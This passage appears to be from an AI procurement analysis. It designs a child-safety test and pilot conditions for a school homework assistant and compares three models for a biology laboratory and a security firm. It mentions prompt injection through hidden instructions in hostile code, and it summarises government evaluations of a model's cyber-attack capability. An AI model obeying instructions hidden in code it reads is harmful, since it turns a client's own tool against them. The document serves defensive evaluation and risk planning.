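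The 0.5% upper bound applies only to the mix of conversations in the test. If the supplier splits the 600 conversations equally among six subjects, such as self-harm, eating disorders, abuse at home, grooming, bullying and drugs, each subject gets 100 and its own upper bound is 3%. Self-harm may deserve more than an equal share.

MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a list of hazards that can serve as a starting point. Its AILuminate benchmark covers child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. The benchmark tests general chatbots in English, so the supplier still needs a school counsellor to write test conversations that sound like pupils. For example, a girl might ask for help with a biology question on calories and not say until her sixth message that she hasn't eaten since Tuesday.

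The counsellor should define a failure in advance, for example as any reply that encourages harm, gives a method for it, or fails to direct a pupil at risk to a person who can help. Another AI model can play the pupils, but people should read every conversation because an automated grader could miss the rare failures the test is meant to find.

Most of the effort would go into reading the 600 conversations, which would take 40 hours at four minutes each. Generating the model's side of them, at ten replies per conversation, should cost less than $10, because CNA puts Haiku 5.5's price for shorter prompts at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens.

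If the assistant fails and staff rewrite the system prompt, they need 600 new conversations. Repeating the old ones would mostly show that staff had fixed the mistakes they already knew about.

### The decision

If the complete service passes the test, the evidence is strong enough for a one-term pilot of Haiku 5.5 with about 300 pupils, but not yet for a launch to all 5,000.

The supplier tests Haiku first, mainly because Anthropic's terms clearly permit the service. Haiku's card also has more figures on the relevant risks, but most come from other settings, and none shows that Haiku is safer for pupils than the other models. If Google confirms that its cloud terms allow pupils, the supplier should put Gemini 3.8 Flash through the same test before choosing between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro could pass too, but the supplier would first have to find a suitable host and build or buy the safeguards.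 There is no published child safety result from which to estimate how much work that would take.

If Haiku fails, the pilot doesn't go ahead. A signed contract with a school or an approaching start of term isn't a reason to lower the pass mark.

The supplier should attach these conditions to the pilot:

- Pupils log in through school accounts, which confirm their age, and see a notice that they are talking to an AI system.
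- A separate filter looks for signs of self-harm or abuse and alerts the school's safeguarding lead. Outside school hours, the pupil also sees a helpline number.
- The assistant accepts only text and the approved course documents. If pupils could upload photographs of their homework, some would upload other things, and the supplier would need image detection and a reporting procedure first.
- A teacher makes any decision about cheating. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations about academic misconduct, and a chatbot's suspicion would be poor evidence anyway.

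With two conversations a week for 12 weeks, 300 pupils would have 7,200 conversations, of which perhaps 72 would involve distress. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one bad reply would be about 30%, so the schools should know about this risk before they agree to the pilot. A term without a failure in those 72 conversations would only put an upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate. The pilot is more useful for finding out how often pupils raise serious problems and what words they use, which the supplier can use to build a better test.

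Several events should reopen the decision: a new model version or filter, a change in either company's terms, a serious failure in the pilot, or a published child safety result for one of the other models. So should any change to the service, such as adding web search, memory of past conversations or pupils under 13. The supplier should name one person who watches for these events and has the authority to switch the assistant off.

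### The same models for a biology laboratory and a security firm

Other buyers would have the same facts about the three models, but they would rank the risks differently and therefore rank the models differently.

| | Homework assistant | Biology laboratory | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Pupils in distress | Refusals of legitimate research | Refusals of authorised security work |
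| Next | Prompt injection, outdated answers | Confidential data, outdated science | Prompt injection, clients' confidential code |
| Lower | CBRNE, cyber misuse | Misuse of the laboratory's account | Misuse of the firm's account |
| Models to try, in order | Haiku, Gemini if the terms allow, Kimi | Gemini, Haiku, Kimi | Kimi, Gemini, Haiku |

The laboratory's users are adults, so Google's age rule no longer matters, but its API terms do forbid use in clinical practice. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 43.5% of the harder problems on BioMysteryBench, a test of bioinformatics research, compared with 34.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. This is only a modest reason to try Gemini 3.8 Flash first, because the result is for the previous model and the comparison didn't include Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month*, in The Indian Express, reports that Haiku's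 safeguards allow research questions in biology and limit requests that Anthropic considers likely to cause harm. Anthropic found that Haiku struggled with long, open-ended research tasks.

Neither company gives a refusal rate for professional biology, so the laboratory should run 100 of its own past questions through both models. A high refusal rate could reverse the order, and so could confidentiality requirements. Google doesn't use prompts from paying API customers to improve its products, but it stores prompts and answers for 30 days when a customer uses its web search option. A laboratory that can't let unpublished results leave its machines would have to rank Kimi first, if it can afford the hardware, and take responsibility for controlling access to the model.

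For the *security firm*, Kimi's one published figure is on the relevant subject, and the firm could run the model privately on a client's code. Haiku did poorly at long attacks even with its cyber safeguards off, completing 3.3% of the challenges in one test, compared with 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Help Net Security reports that Haiku's normal safeguards block penetration testing, though security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Gemini's card gives no cyber score, but Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold, which suggests substantial skill. The firm would have to find out how much of that skill the safeguards would let it use.

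Two governments have also evaluated Kimi K3, which is rare for an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the joint study by the British and American AI institutes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 completed a full simulated attack on a network without active defenders in one of ten attempts. It produced no complete exploits in a set of 41 tasks, while leading American models produced 20. K3.1 Pro outperformed K3 on Moonshot's own test, so the institutes' results may understate what the newer model can do. The firm may find that a restricted model from an American developer, with approved access, beats all three candidates.

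If the firm chooses Kimi, it should run the model on an isolated machine, because hostile code may contain hidden instructions and there is no published figure for how well the model resists them. The firm should also keep its own copy of the weights. The Indian Express reports that China has proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws, and these controls might affect later versions of the model.
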